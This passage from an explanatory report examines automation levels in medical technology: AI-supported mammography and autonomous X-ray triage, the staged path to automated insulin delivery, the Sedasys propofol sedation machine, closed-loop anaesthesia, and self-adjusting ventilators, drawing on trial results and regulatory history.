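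The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The counts were 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

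The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This 12% difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse than screening without it, and it did.

An earlier analysis of the trial found 44% fewer readings, close to the 50% reduction from having one radiologist instead of two read every mammogram. No scheme can save more than that while a person still reads every scan. The trial's design makes it impossible to separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effect of the marks. The marks may explain more of the improvement in detection, since removing a second reader is unlikely to find more cancers by itself. The results also come from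 one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

This is Level 2 on Ghuwalewala's scale because a radiologist approved every result. The software had no authority over the diagnosis, but it did decide how closely people would check a scan. That was its most unusual function, and the level doesn't account for it.

Saving much more than half of the readings means leaving some mammograms unread. In September 2026 Vara received a Class IIb certificate for software that does this. The software can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara says around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the potential saving is large.

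Vara monitors equipment, cancer detection and the rate at which a site recalls women for more tests. If these measures move outside set limits, the fallback is for the site to return to full reading by radiologists. This could catch a gradual decline or a faulty machine, but not a single missed tumour at a site whose averages look fine. Vara presents the monitoring as its way of meeting the European AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Oxipit's Leiden case study, however, cites the same act and Dutch law as reasons that a physician must validate each result.

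### Should a person read every scan?

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists calls for a human in the loop in its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024). A month later, the college argued that even a small error can have serious consequences in diagnosing or treating cancer, and that professionals must stay involved however advanced the AI becomes. It supports this with an account of the risks, not with trial results. The argument works well for a cancer diagnosis but less clearly for normal chest X-rays, where the alternative to autonomous reading may be a long wait. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK had waited more than 30 days for a report.

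The American College of Radiology and RSNA took a similar position earlier, urging the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They wanted assurance that algorithms would be as safe as the physicians they replaced, including when using context and spotting secondary findings.

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued in a 2025 editorial for giving AI and radiologists separate roles. They say working side by side often fails because radiologists don't know when to trust the software, so they either ignore it or rely on it too much. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three alternatives. The AI can go first, for example by gathering the patient's history, before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first and leave the report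 to the AI. Or the hospital can divide the cases, giving some to AI alone, some to radiologists and some to both. ChestLink divides cases this way.

Topol cites as evidence several recent studies of generative AI in which doctors and AI together did not show the expected benefit, though he adds that it is early for a definitive assessment. The MASAI trial complicates the argument, because radiologists who saw the AI's scores and marks did better than pairs of radiologists without them. But the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether separating the AI's work more cleanly from the radiologists' would have done even better.

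At RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025, two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated autonomous chest X-ray reading. Saurabh Jha, arguing for it, compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, data that no pathologist rechecks by hand. Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, reports that Jha would have AI answer three questions about portable X-rays: where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether a lung has collapsed. The comparison is most persuasive for hospital patients, whom staff watch closely and often X-ray again, but a family doctor's patient may go home with a normal report and have no other test. Radiologists also have no agreed definition of a normal X-ray, whereas laboratories have an agreed way to count white cells.

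Warren Gefter, arguing against, cited reports in which AI described a hip implant on a chest X-ray or referred to earlier scans that didn't exist. He also said that hospitals lack reliable ways to detect in real time when a system's performance starts to drift. But he accepted that AI does well at narrow tasks, including identifying normal X-rays and screening for tuberculosis where radiologists are scarce, so the two men disagree less about normal X-rays than the debate format suggests. The invented findings he cited come from software that writes full reports, and a program that can issue only a normal report has little opportunity to make that kind of mistake.

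Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford was supposed to pick a winner but declined. Her study had found unsupported statements in up to 20% of AI-generated reports. She also cited a trial of nearly 12,000 X-rays in which AI drafts sped up radiologists' work without replacing them. The drafts cut reading time from about 189 seconds to 160, with no significant difference in the quality of the final reports.

She was more worried that different systems write completely different reports on the same X-ray. A 2026 comparison of commercial products for detecting lung cancer also found minimal agreement about which patients to flag, according to EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*.

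## The staged path to an automated artificial pancreas

Unlike software that reads a scan, an automated insulin system has a continuing task, treating the same person every few minutes, day and night. Its stages of automation also do not derive from the driving levels. The diabetes charity JDRF proposed six steps towards an artificial pancreas in 2009, a year before BASt drew up the degrees of automation that SAE later adapted.

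The ladder is for people with type 1 diabetes, whose immune system has destroyed the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. They must take insulin for life. Too little leaves their glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and heart over the years, while too much can make them unconscious within hours or kill them.

### Sensor, controller, pump and patient

A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between cells. A control algorithm, or controller, runs on the pump, a phone or a handset and calculates how much insulin to give, usually every 5 to 10 minutes. The pump delivers the insulin under the skin as a steady background supply (basal insulin) and as larger single doses (boluses). The three parts form a closed loop that repeatedly measures glucose and adjusts insulin without a person ordering each change.

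The patient is the operator. She replaces the sensor and the pump's tubing, tells the controller about meals and exercise, answers alarms, and eats sugar when her glucose falls too low. If the patient is a small child, a parent does these jobs.

A simple controller could turn a forecast into a dose like this:

dose = (forecast glucose − target glucose) ÷ sensitivity − insulin on board

Sensitivity is how much one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. Insulin on board is the insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act, and the forecast here excludes its effect. Suppose the forecast is 240 mg/dL, the target is 120, one unit lowers glucose by 40, and 1 unit is still on board. The formula gives (240 − 120) ÷ 40 − 1 = 2 units. If the controller also limits insulin on board to 2.5 units, it can give only 1.5 units now and has to wait before giving more.

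Without the last term, the controller would overdose people. Injected insulin takes hours to finish working, so glucose may still be high half an hour after an adequate dose. A controller that used only the glucose reading would then give the dose again, and although the pump can stop delivering insulin, it can't remove what it has already delivered.

Commercial controllers are more elaborate. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* (Lakshman, Boughton and Hovorka, 2023) describes the two main designs. Model predictive control forecasts glucose, taking active insulin into account. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control responds to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing.

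### JDRF's six steps

JDRF's board took up the project in October 2005 after a bitter argument. Many members thought the charity's money should go only towards a cure. At a government research meeting that December, a prominent scientist warned "you're going to kill people", according to the charity's published history. JDRF had spent $171 million on the research by 2024, when it was renamed Breakthrough T1D.

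The table uses the steps listed in *New technologies for diabetes*. The European dates for the first two steps come from *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*.

| Step | What the system does | First products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops insulin when glucose is low and the patient doesn't answer the alarm | MiniMed Veo, Europe, 2009 |
| 2 | Reduces or stops insulin when it forecasts a low | MiniMed 640G, Europe, January 2015; Tandem Basal-IQ, 2018 |
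| 3 | Also adds insulin when it forecasts a high | None |
| 4, hybrid closed loop | Adjusts insulin continuously, but the patient gives doses for meals | MiniMed 670G, 2016; Tandem Control-IQ, 2019 |
| 5, full closed loop | Does all the dosing, with insulin only | None cleared by January 2026 |
| 6, full closed loop with several hormones | Does all the dosing, with insulin and another hormone such as glucagon | Inreda, Europe, by 2023 |

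In Step 1, the machine takes over when the person fails to respond, which reverses the usual fallback. The Veo stopped insulin for two hours. This is a tolerable safe state for that long, but not indefinitely, because acids build up dangerously in the blood of a person with no insulin. J3016 would leave such an emergency stop outside its levels, as it does automatic braking.

Companies didn't bring the steps to market in order. Step 3 worked in trials, but no company sold it, because hybrid systems overtook it. Inreda, a Dutch company, then got a European certificate for a Step 6 system while Step 5 was still experimental. Inreda's system can also give glucagon, which raises glucose, so it has a way to correct an insulin dose that turns out to be too large. However, it needs a second pump, and the patient has to replace the liquid glucagon every day. Lakshman and colleagues estimate that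 only about 125 people use it.

Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, write that no commercial system is cleared to work without meal announcements. That appears to overlook Inreda, but it is true of insulin-only systems. People who want an insulin-only system that works this way currently have to build it themselves. Patients and their families began connecting commercial pumps and sensors to their own open-source algorithms in 2013, and some run these systems without announcing meals. Those systems are therefore at a higher step than any approved insulin-only product, but no regulator has checked them.

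### A forgotten meal of 60 grams

Suppose a woman with a glucose of 120 mg/dL eats a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate and forgets to enter it in her pump. One unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate for her or lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, so the meal needs 6 units. With only her background insulin, her glucose would rise toward 120 + 6 × 40 = 360 mg/dL.

At Step 1, the pump does nothing about the rise, since her glucose isn't low. She has to notice it, or hear an alarm, and give herself a correction dose. If she gives too much, the pump can at least stop the background insulin once she is low.

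At Step 4, the controller detects that her glucose is rising and adds insulin, but late and cautiously. *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 young people aged 11 to 18 who already used one of two hybrid systems. Each ate identical breakfasts with and without announcing them. Glucose peaked at 226 mg/dL on average when they didn't announce the meal and 182 when they did. After four hours it was back near its starting point either way. These breakfasts had only 30 grams of carbohydrate, half as much as the woman's meal, so her glucose would presumably go higher and take longer to come down. The paper cites evidence that hybrid systems can handle about 20 grams of unannounced carbohydrate without losing control of glucose.

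The two systems performed differently even though they are on the same step. Two hours after an unannounced breakfast, glucose had risen by 56 mg/dL with the MiniMed 780G and by 87 mg/dL with Control-IQ, possibly because the 780G can give up to 12 automatic correction doses an hour and Control-IQ only one. But each young person kept their own system, and the two systems used different sensors, so the trial tests the effect of announcing meals better than it compares the controllers.

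Entering a meal late can be worse than not entering it at all. If the controller has already given 3 extra units when the woman enters her 60 grams an hour later, and the pump then gives the full 6, she gets 3 more units than the meal needs. By calculation, that would take her glucose to zero, so the controller would cut her background insulin and she would have to eat something quickly.

At Step 5, she no longer has to announce the meal, so the controller has to work out from her glucose that she has eaten. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms for unannounced meals. The typical detector took 25 to 40 minutes to notice a meal and caught 88% of them. About 7% of its detections were false, and a false detection can lead to insulin for a meal that nobody ate. Much of this evidence comes from simulated patients.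 Some controllers respond to the rise in glucose without first deciding whether she has eaten, but they face the same delay, and the insulin then takes time to act.

### Time in range, with and without meal announcements

Most trials report time in range, the share of the day that the sensor reads between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The trial behind the 670G compared 124 participants with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra attention they received.

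A stronger trial, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 or older to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor with no closed loop. Over six months, average time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day.

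The iLet bionic pancreas requires less input from the patient, who reports whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller for that time of day instead of counting carbohydrates. Lakshman and colleagues report that, in a randomised trial of 165 children and adolescents, time in range rose by 10 percentage points over 13 weeks compared with standard care. JDRF's roadmap puts both the iLet and Control-IQ at Step 4, although estimating a meal's size is much easier than counting its carbohydrates.

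Several newer trials have dropped the announcement. Lal and colleagues describe CLOSE-IT, which tested the open-source system AndroidAPS. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports the first human trial of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* covers AIDANET, whose controller is a small neural network. *Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes* reports a trial of a two-hormone system.

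| System | Participants and length | Time in range, meals unannounced | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidAPS (CLOSE-IT) | Adults, 12 weeks, randomised | 66% | 69% with meals announced |
| MiniMed Vivera | 24 adults, three weeks per phase | 73.8% | 82.3% with meals announced |
| AIDANET | 6 adults, one week | 67.7% | 70.5% with a simplified meal dose |
| Two-hormone system | Adolescents, randomised crossover | 74.9% | 61.3% on other treatment |

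CLOSE-IT is the most informative about everyday life, because it ran longest and randomly assigned people to stop or continue announcing meals. The adjusted difference between the two groups was 2.2 percentage points, small enough to meet the trial's standard for "not unacceptably worse". But the results are preliminary, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

With Vivera, leaving out meal announcements reduced time in range by 8.5 percentage points, or about two hours a day. Participants already spent about 83% of their time in range on the 780G, so their time in range had further to fall than most patients'. In a third phase, they announced meals only when they felt like it and reached 76.7%. Many people would probably accept that lower figure if they didn't have to think about every meal.

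The two-hormone result looks best, but its comparison group included people on injections and ordinary pumps as well as hybrid systems. Time in range was 95.0% at night, against 68.1% during the day. People rarely eat or exercise at night, which removes the hardest parts of the task. Even an ordinary hybrid system does all the dosing while its user sleeps, so it is in effect fully automated within that operating domain.

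*Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* is a network meta-analysis, which combines trials that didn't all compare the same treatments. It estimates that time in range is 19.7 percentage points higher with a hybrid system than with a pump alone, 24.1 higher with an advanced hybrid and 25.5 higher with a full closed loop. The last figure could be anywhere from 11.1 to 39.9, so although full automation ranks first, the analysis doesn't show that it beats an advanced hybrid. For now, the main argument for full automation is that it saves patients work.

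The latest US decisions haven't introduced full automation either. In October 2026 the FDA cleared twiist, already used for type 1 diabetes, for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. In the trial of 307 adults, time in range rose from 57% to 73% in 13 weeks. In November the agency cleared a tubeless pump that people can wear for up to seven days, according to its maker, MiniMed (2026). The first decision widened the operating domain and the second improved the hardware, but neither change corresponds to a step on JDRF's ladder.

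### One task and one outcome

JDRF's stages work better than most medical scales because they cover a single task, keeping glucose within limits, so trials can measure how well every insulin system performs in the same unit. Bitterman's levels cover both a program that highlights a shadow on a scan and one that chooses a treatment, and there is no common unit for comparing the two.

Most steps also keep the functions of earlier ones. *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* describes how the 670G kept the 640G's ability to stop insulin when it predicted low glucose, and added continuous insulin adjustment. At each of the first five steps, the patient hands over another job: first responding to lows, then anticipating them, then dealing with highs, and finally dosing for meals. Because she does less at each higher step, the scale is ordinal, which SAE says its own levels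 are not.

Step 6 adds another hormone but, unlike the earlier steps, does not take over any more of the patient's work. Researchers have tested two-hormone systems that still require simple meal announcements. These systems could be classed as Step 4, based on the work left to the patient, or as Step 6, based on the number of hormones.

Step 5 is also ambiguous. Lal and colleagues note that some people call a system fully closed if it needs no meal announcements, some only if it needs no input at all, and others only if no human operates or oversees it. They would divide the top of the scale by what the patient still has to do. A patient who no longer has to announce meals may still have to announce exercise, allow for illness and deal with broken equipment.

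*Pathway to Artificial Pancreas Systems Revisited* (Kowalski, 2015), by the scientist who led JDRF's project, argued that the roadmap needed updating. The latest revision, from October 2026, replaces the roadmap's steps with classes based on results. According to Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, a fully closed system must work without requiring users to announce meals or activity, and its class depends on how much of the time it keeps glucose in a tighter range, 70 to 140 mg/dL. The threshold is more than 50% of the time for Class 3, 70% for Class 2 and 90% for Class 1. Glucose must also be below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time, and trials must show that distress and quality of life improve in people who started with poor scores and don't get worse in the rest. Class 1a adds an exercise test.

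The two-hormone system in the adolescent trial would pass the glucose tests for Class 3 but would be far from Class 2. Participants spent a median of 54.3% of the time in the tighter range and almost no time below 54 mg/dL.

A trial can test whether a system meets a class like this, which isn't true of a driving level. Requiring trials to include people who are struggling is also a good safeguard against results inflated by highly motivated volunteers. But the classes measure performance, so they show even less about who has authority than the old steps did. A Class 1 system could let its user both change the target and refuse a dose, or do neither.

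### Who takes over, and who sets the limits

At every stage, the patient is the fallback. If the tubing blocks, the sensor comes off or the phone loses its connection, no clinician is watching, so she has to notice the problem, replace the part and perhaps inject insulin by hand. In J3016's terms, she would be a fallback-ready user, but she did not choose the role, has to fill it even while asleep, and may be a child.

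Lakshman and colleagues cite a study of the 670G in which 33% of users had stopped using the closed loop within a year. People also complain about alarms and lost connections. Later systems have done much better, with typical users keeping the loop on more than 80% of the time. While the loop is off, a system is at a lower step of automation, regardless of how it is marketed.

The patient also has more authority than her stage of automation suggests. She can suspend or remove the pump at any stage, while a Level 4 car may delay handing back control. Users of open-source systems can choose whether to announce each meal, so they can move between stages several times a day.

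Doctors keep a different kind of authority through the device's settings. In the simple dosing formula, the controller calculates the forecast and the insulin on board, but a clinician may have chosen the target, the sensitivity and the limit. Bellini reports that twiist relies on programmed background rates and sensitivity, and that raising its maximum background rate lets it bring down high glucose quickly. A doctor can therefore make the same device dose more or less aggressively without changing its step. Other controllers need less input from the doctor. Vivera starts from the patient's total daily insulin alone, and several systems revise their own estimates as they run.

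Finally, a step belongs to a whole system, but the FDA allows companies to clear the sensor, the pump and the controller as separate interoperable parts. One controller can then run with different pumps. Tidepool Loop, a controller that grew out of the patients' open-source movement, got its clearance under this framework, according to Lal and colleagues. In Europe, CamAPS FX already runs with pumps from two makers and sensors from two others. It is also licensed for pregnancy and for children from the age of one, while Diabeloop's controller, also a hybrid, is for adults only and excludes pregnancy. (Hovorka, one of Lakshman's co-authors, is a director of the company behind CamAPS FX.)

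Swapping a part doesn't change who announces the meals, so the system stays at the same step. It can still change how well the system works, because the controller depends on accurate readings from the sensor and correct doses from the pump. To know what a patient is wearing, a hospital would need the names of all three parts, their settings and the patients they are licensed for, as well as the step.

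## Closed-loop sedation, anaesthesia and ventilation

A sedated patient who stops breathing needs someone else to rescue her within minutes, whereas a person whose insulin pump fails usually has an hour or two to deal with it. Closed-loop systems in operating rooms and intensive care units therefore run with clinicians close by, and it is often hard to say whether the clinicians or the machine is in control.

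### From a signal to a dose

Most closed loops for sedation and anaesthesia deliver propofol, an injected drug that acts within about a minute and wears off quickly. Too much propofol stops a patient's breathing, and no drug reverses its effects. A moderately sedated patient still responds to speech or touch, a deeply sedated one may respond only to pain, and one under general anaesthesia doesn't respond at all. The same dose can leave one patient drowsy and another unconscious.

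The controller needs a signal that shows how strongly the drug is affecting the patient. Under general anaesthesia, this is usually a processed electroencephalogram (EEG). Electrodes on the forehead record the brain's electrical activity, and software turns this into a number such as the bispectral index (BIS), which runs from 0 for no activity to 100 for fully awake. Anaesthetists generally aim for 40 to 60. A lightly sedated patient can still answer a prompt, so a machine can test her responses directly. Sensors for breathing and blood oxygen show whether she has had too much of the drug.

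CLADS, a propofol controller described in *Robotic Anesthesia*, changes the infusion rate according to how far the BIS is from a target of 50 and how long the infusion has been running. It also allows for the time the monitor takes to average the EEG and the time a change at the pump takes to reach the blood and have its full effect. As with insulin, a controller that ignored these delays would give too much propofol.

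The signal can also be wrong or disappear. Electric surgical instruments, muscle-relaxing drugs and movement can distort the EEG. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives the example of a pump that alerts the staff and continues at a fixed, preset rate if a sensor comes off. The safest response depends on the patient. Stopping propofol is usually right during a colonoscopy, but halfway through an operation it could let the patient wake up. A ventilator can't safely stop if the patient isn't breathing on her own.

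### What Sedasys could do

The best-documented case is Sedasys, a propofol sedation machine from Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson. It was for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the mouth to the stomach. The US label for propofol limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia, and Ethicon wanted a gastroenterologist and a nurse without that training to be able to give it.

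The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes how Sedasys worked. The team entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a first dose from that rate and the patient's weight. It gave this dose over three minutes, then continued at the chosen rate. It measured blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, but not EEG. A handset also vibrated while a recorded prompt asked the patient to press a button, and the patient's responses limited how far the team could raise the rate.

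| What the sensors showed | What Sedasys did by itself | What it left to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation below 96% | Increased the flow of oxygen | Nothing |
| Saturation down to 92%, or slowing breathing | Suspended propofol, then restarted it at a lower rate once the patient recovered | Checking the patient |
| Dangerously low oxygen, or no breathing | Stopped propofol | Helping her breathe, and restarting the drug |
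| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure | Sounded an alarm | Deciding whether to change the dose |

Sedasys could cut the dose by itself, but only a person could raise it above the chosen rate. The team responded to changes in heart rate and blood pressure because the right response depends on the cause. Low blood pressure, for example, might be a fainting reaction to the procedure, and reducing the propofol may not be the right treatment.

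The team could also press a button for an extra dose of 0.25 mg per kilogram. For a 70 kg patient, that is 17.5 mg in 14 seconds. The highest permitted starting rate would take more than three minutes to deliver the same amount. Sedasys enforced a 90-second wait between extra doses. If the patient had stopped breathing, it warned the team against giving an extra dose but would still deliver one. In the main trial, staff used the button in 77% of colonoscopies, and these doses made up 27% of the propofol. Staff therefore still made many of the dosing decisions.

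### A thousand patients and two decisions

In 2007, the trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight sites to Sedasys or to the usual sedation, midazolam with an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. The main measure combined how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%.

| Result | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
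|---|---|---|
| Oxygen shortfall, colonoscopy (seconds × percentage points) | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Oxygen shortfall, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction, colonoscopy (out of 100) | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Patients more deeply sedated than intended | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |

The improvement in oxygen levels was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. About 35% of colonoscopy patients sedated with Sedasys stopped breathing for more than 30 seconds at least once, compared with 33% of those given the usual drugs.

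The two groups also received different drugs, so the trial couldn't separate the effect of the machine from that of propofol. Propofol's short action may explain much of the faster recovery. An anaesthetist giving propofol by hand would have been a more useful comparison. After refusing approval, the FDA wanted more data with anaesthesiologists in the control group, and the company replied that the agency had never raised the idea before, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC Review.

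In May 2009 an advisory panel voted 8–2 for approval of Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys with conditions. The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected at the meeting. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's concerns, which included too little safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports that the FDA refused the application in 2010 and that Johnson & Johnson appealed.

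The FDA refused for three reasons. The cases of unintended deep sedation didn't support letting a wider group of staff give propofol. No clinical study had shown that Ethicon's training would prepare those staff to handle such cases. An extra course in managing the airway wasn't enough for people without training in general anaesthesia. The whole trial had only 17 cases of deep sedation, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. But the agency's concern would have applied even without a difference, because the proposed staff might be unable to rescue a patient whom either method had sedated too deeply.

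The company later dropped its appeal in return for a new review, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J’s Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input*. The FDA granted Sedasys premarket approval on 3 May 2013 for use in adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. The team member in charge of sedation needed special training and could have no other job during the procedure. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site and immediately available.

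Ethicon could try to get this last condition lifted by running two studies. One would follow 866 patients to see whether staff responded to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure would keep the condition in place. The other would start with 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue one. The alarm study stopped after 51 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

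### Why Sedasys left the market

Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in March 2016. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* had put the potential US market at 15 million procedures, but only "a handful of facilities" were using the machine by the end, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. The company said it wanted to focus on other devices. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* reports that the decision was part of a wider restructuring and that a company insider described sales as weak. None of this explains why so few hospitals bought it.

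One explanation is that Sedasys was approved only for minimal to moderate sedation, while many doctors and patients had become used to the deeper sedation that an anaesthetist can give. Doctors in the trial were much happier with Sedasys than with midazolam, so its sedation was deep enough to improve on midazolam. But the trial doesn't show whether doctors who already worked with an anaesthetist would have accepted it. The frequent use of the extra-dose button may suggest that the steady rate was often too low, although it could also reflect brief moments of discomfort, which the button was meant to treat.

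Cost may also explain the weak sales. The machine appealed financially because a clinic could use propofol without paying for an anaesthetist at each procedure. The approval weakened that appeal by requiring the clinic to keep an anaesthesia professional on site, as well as a trained person solely to manage sedation. A hospital that already had anaesthetists in the building could meet the condition fairly easily, but a small endoscopy clinic might have had to hire one. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because weak sales alone don't show that price or insurance payment was the obstacle.

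Opposition from anaesthetists is the best documented. They objected before the 2010 refusal, and Becker's ASC Review describes "tremendous pushback" against the sale and marketing of the machine. They had a serious safety argument and also stood to lose work. Their opposition probably helped delay approval. Its effect on sales is harder to judge, but the on-site condition meant a clinic needed the cooperation of at least one anaesthesia professional to use the machine.

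A recall of SEDASYS also ran from May 2015 to May 2016. The FDA put it in Class 1, its most serious category, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. It is unclear whether the recall influenced the withdrawal. The on-site condition seems the most important factor overall, because it made the machine harder to justify on cost and gave its opponents more influence over its use.

### Time on target and what happens to patients

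Other systems control general anaesthesia, with an anaesthetist in the room. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Closed-loop control increased the time the BIS stayed within 10 units of its target by 17.6%. Patients spent less time too deeply anaesthetised, with a BIS below 40, and no more time above 60, where they might be too lightly anaesthetised. They also had their breathing tubes removed sooner. The amount of propofol used and the use of drugs to support blood pressure didn't differ.

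The reviewers conclude that the systems have a superior safety profile, but this goes further than the results support. A BIS controller is designed to keep the BIS near its target, so doing this better than a busy person is a fairly modest achievement. Very deep anaesthesia may contribute to confusion after surgery, and very light anaesthesia to patients remembering the operation, but better BIS control doesn't establish that either happened less often.

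The advantage also depends on the quality of the manual care. In *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, the anaesthetists in the comparison group also watched the BIS and used a pump that calculated the concentration of propofol in the body. They kept the BIS between 40 and 60 for 80% of the time, compared with 84% under closed-loop control. For anaesthetists who already have good equipment, closed-loop control may add little.

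*Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration* (Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, 2024) reviewed 32 randomised trials of several drugs. With closed-loop noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, patients spent 14.9 percentage points less time outside their pressure targets. Patients recovered 1.3 minutes faster after closed-loop propofol and 9 minutes faster after closed-loop muscle relaxants. Probably only the 9-minute difference could matter to a hospital with a full operating list. Most of the trials had a moderate or high risk of bias, and the certainty of the evidence was low or very low for most outcomes. Spataru and colleagues call the technology a research tool whose balance of risk and benefit remains uncertain.

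### Ventilators that adjust themselves

Staff usually adjust breathing support only from time to time. Between checks, a patient's oxygen level can fall below the prescribed range, or she can keep receiving more oxygen than she needs, according to Critical Care Reviews. A closed-loop ventilator can adjust its support continuously.

SmartCare, from the German company Dräger, automates weaning, the gradual withdrawal of a ventilator's support. It measures the patient's breathing rate, the size of her breaths and the carbon dioxide she exhales, and raises or lowers the pressure that assists each breath. When she needs little help, it tests her breathing with minimal support. If she passes, it alerts the staff that she may be ready to come off the ventilator, and they decide whether to take her off.

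INTELLiVENT-ASV, from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, has a wider task. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* explains that clinicians choose settings for the patient's condition, such as severe lung injury or brain injury, and these settings determine the target ranges for oxygen and carbon dioxide. The ventilator then selects the size and rate of breaths that require the least work, and adjusts the oxygen and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. It can also reduce its support and test whether the patient can breathe alone. Staff can override any setting, and they decide when to remove the tube, although the trial's protocol, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, calls the mode "fully automated".

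Early studies suggested that INTELLiVENT-ASV, a closed-loop ventilation mode, could save work. *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* randomly assigned 24 patients with severe lung injury. Clinicians made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours with INTELLiVENT-ASV and 17 without it. *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* found that staff could use the mode for 95% of ventilation time, though two of its authors worked for or later joined the maker.

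Some evidence also suggested that automated weaning in general helped patients. NEJM Clinician describes a meta-analysis of 62 randomised trials with about 5,000 patients, in which adults spent 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator and 2 fewer days in hospital. The analysis combines several kinds of system, so it can't show how much SmartCare or any other single product contributed.

The much larger ACTiVE trial then tested INTELLiVENT-ASV at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports results for 1,201 adults. The main outcome was the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with the closed loop and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deaths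 within 28 days were also similar, at 37.2% and 36.5%.

The closed loop did score better on ventilation quality, which measured whether settings such as breath size and oxygen stayed in favourable ranges, but only 13% of patients had enough data for that analysis. Severe lack of oxygen was less common with the closed loop (16.0% against 21.1%), as was the need for rescue treatments such as turning the patient face down (14.4% against 20.3%). Neither difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

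ACTiVE is better evidence than the small trials for hospitals that already ventilate patients well. Staff in its comparison group followed a lung-protection protocol and checked at least three times a day whether patients could breathe with less support. NEJM Clinician points out that most of the earlier trials were small or took place in units where practice varied. A hospital with too few trained staff might gain more from automation, but ACTiVE didn't test this. In both groups, the outcome also depended on when clinicians decided to remove the tube, and even perfect ventilator adjustments could have had little effect on that timing.

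### Rules without numbered levels

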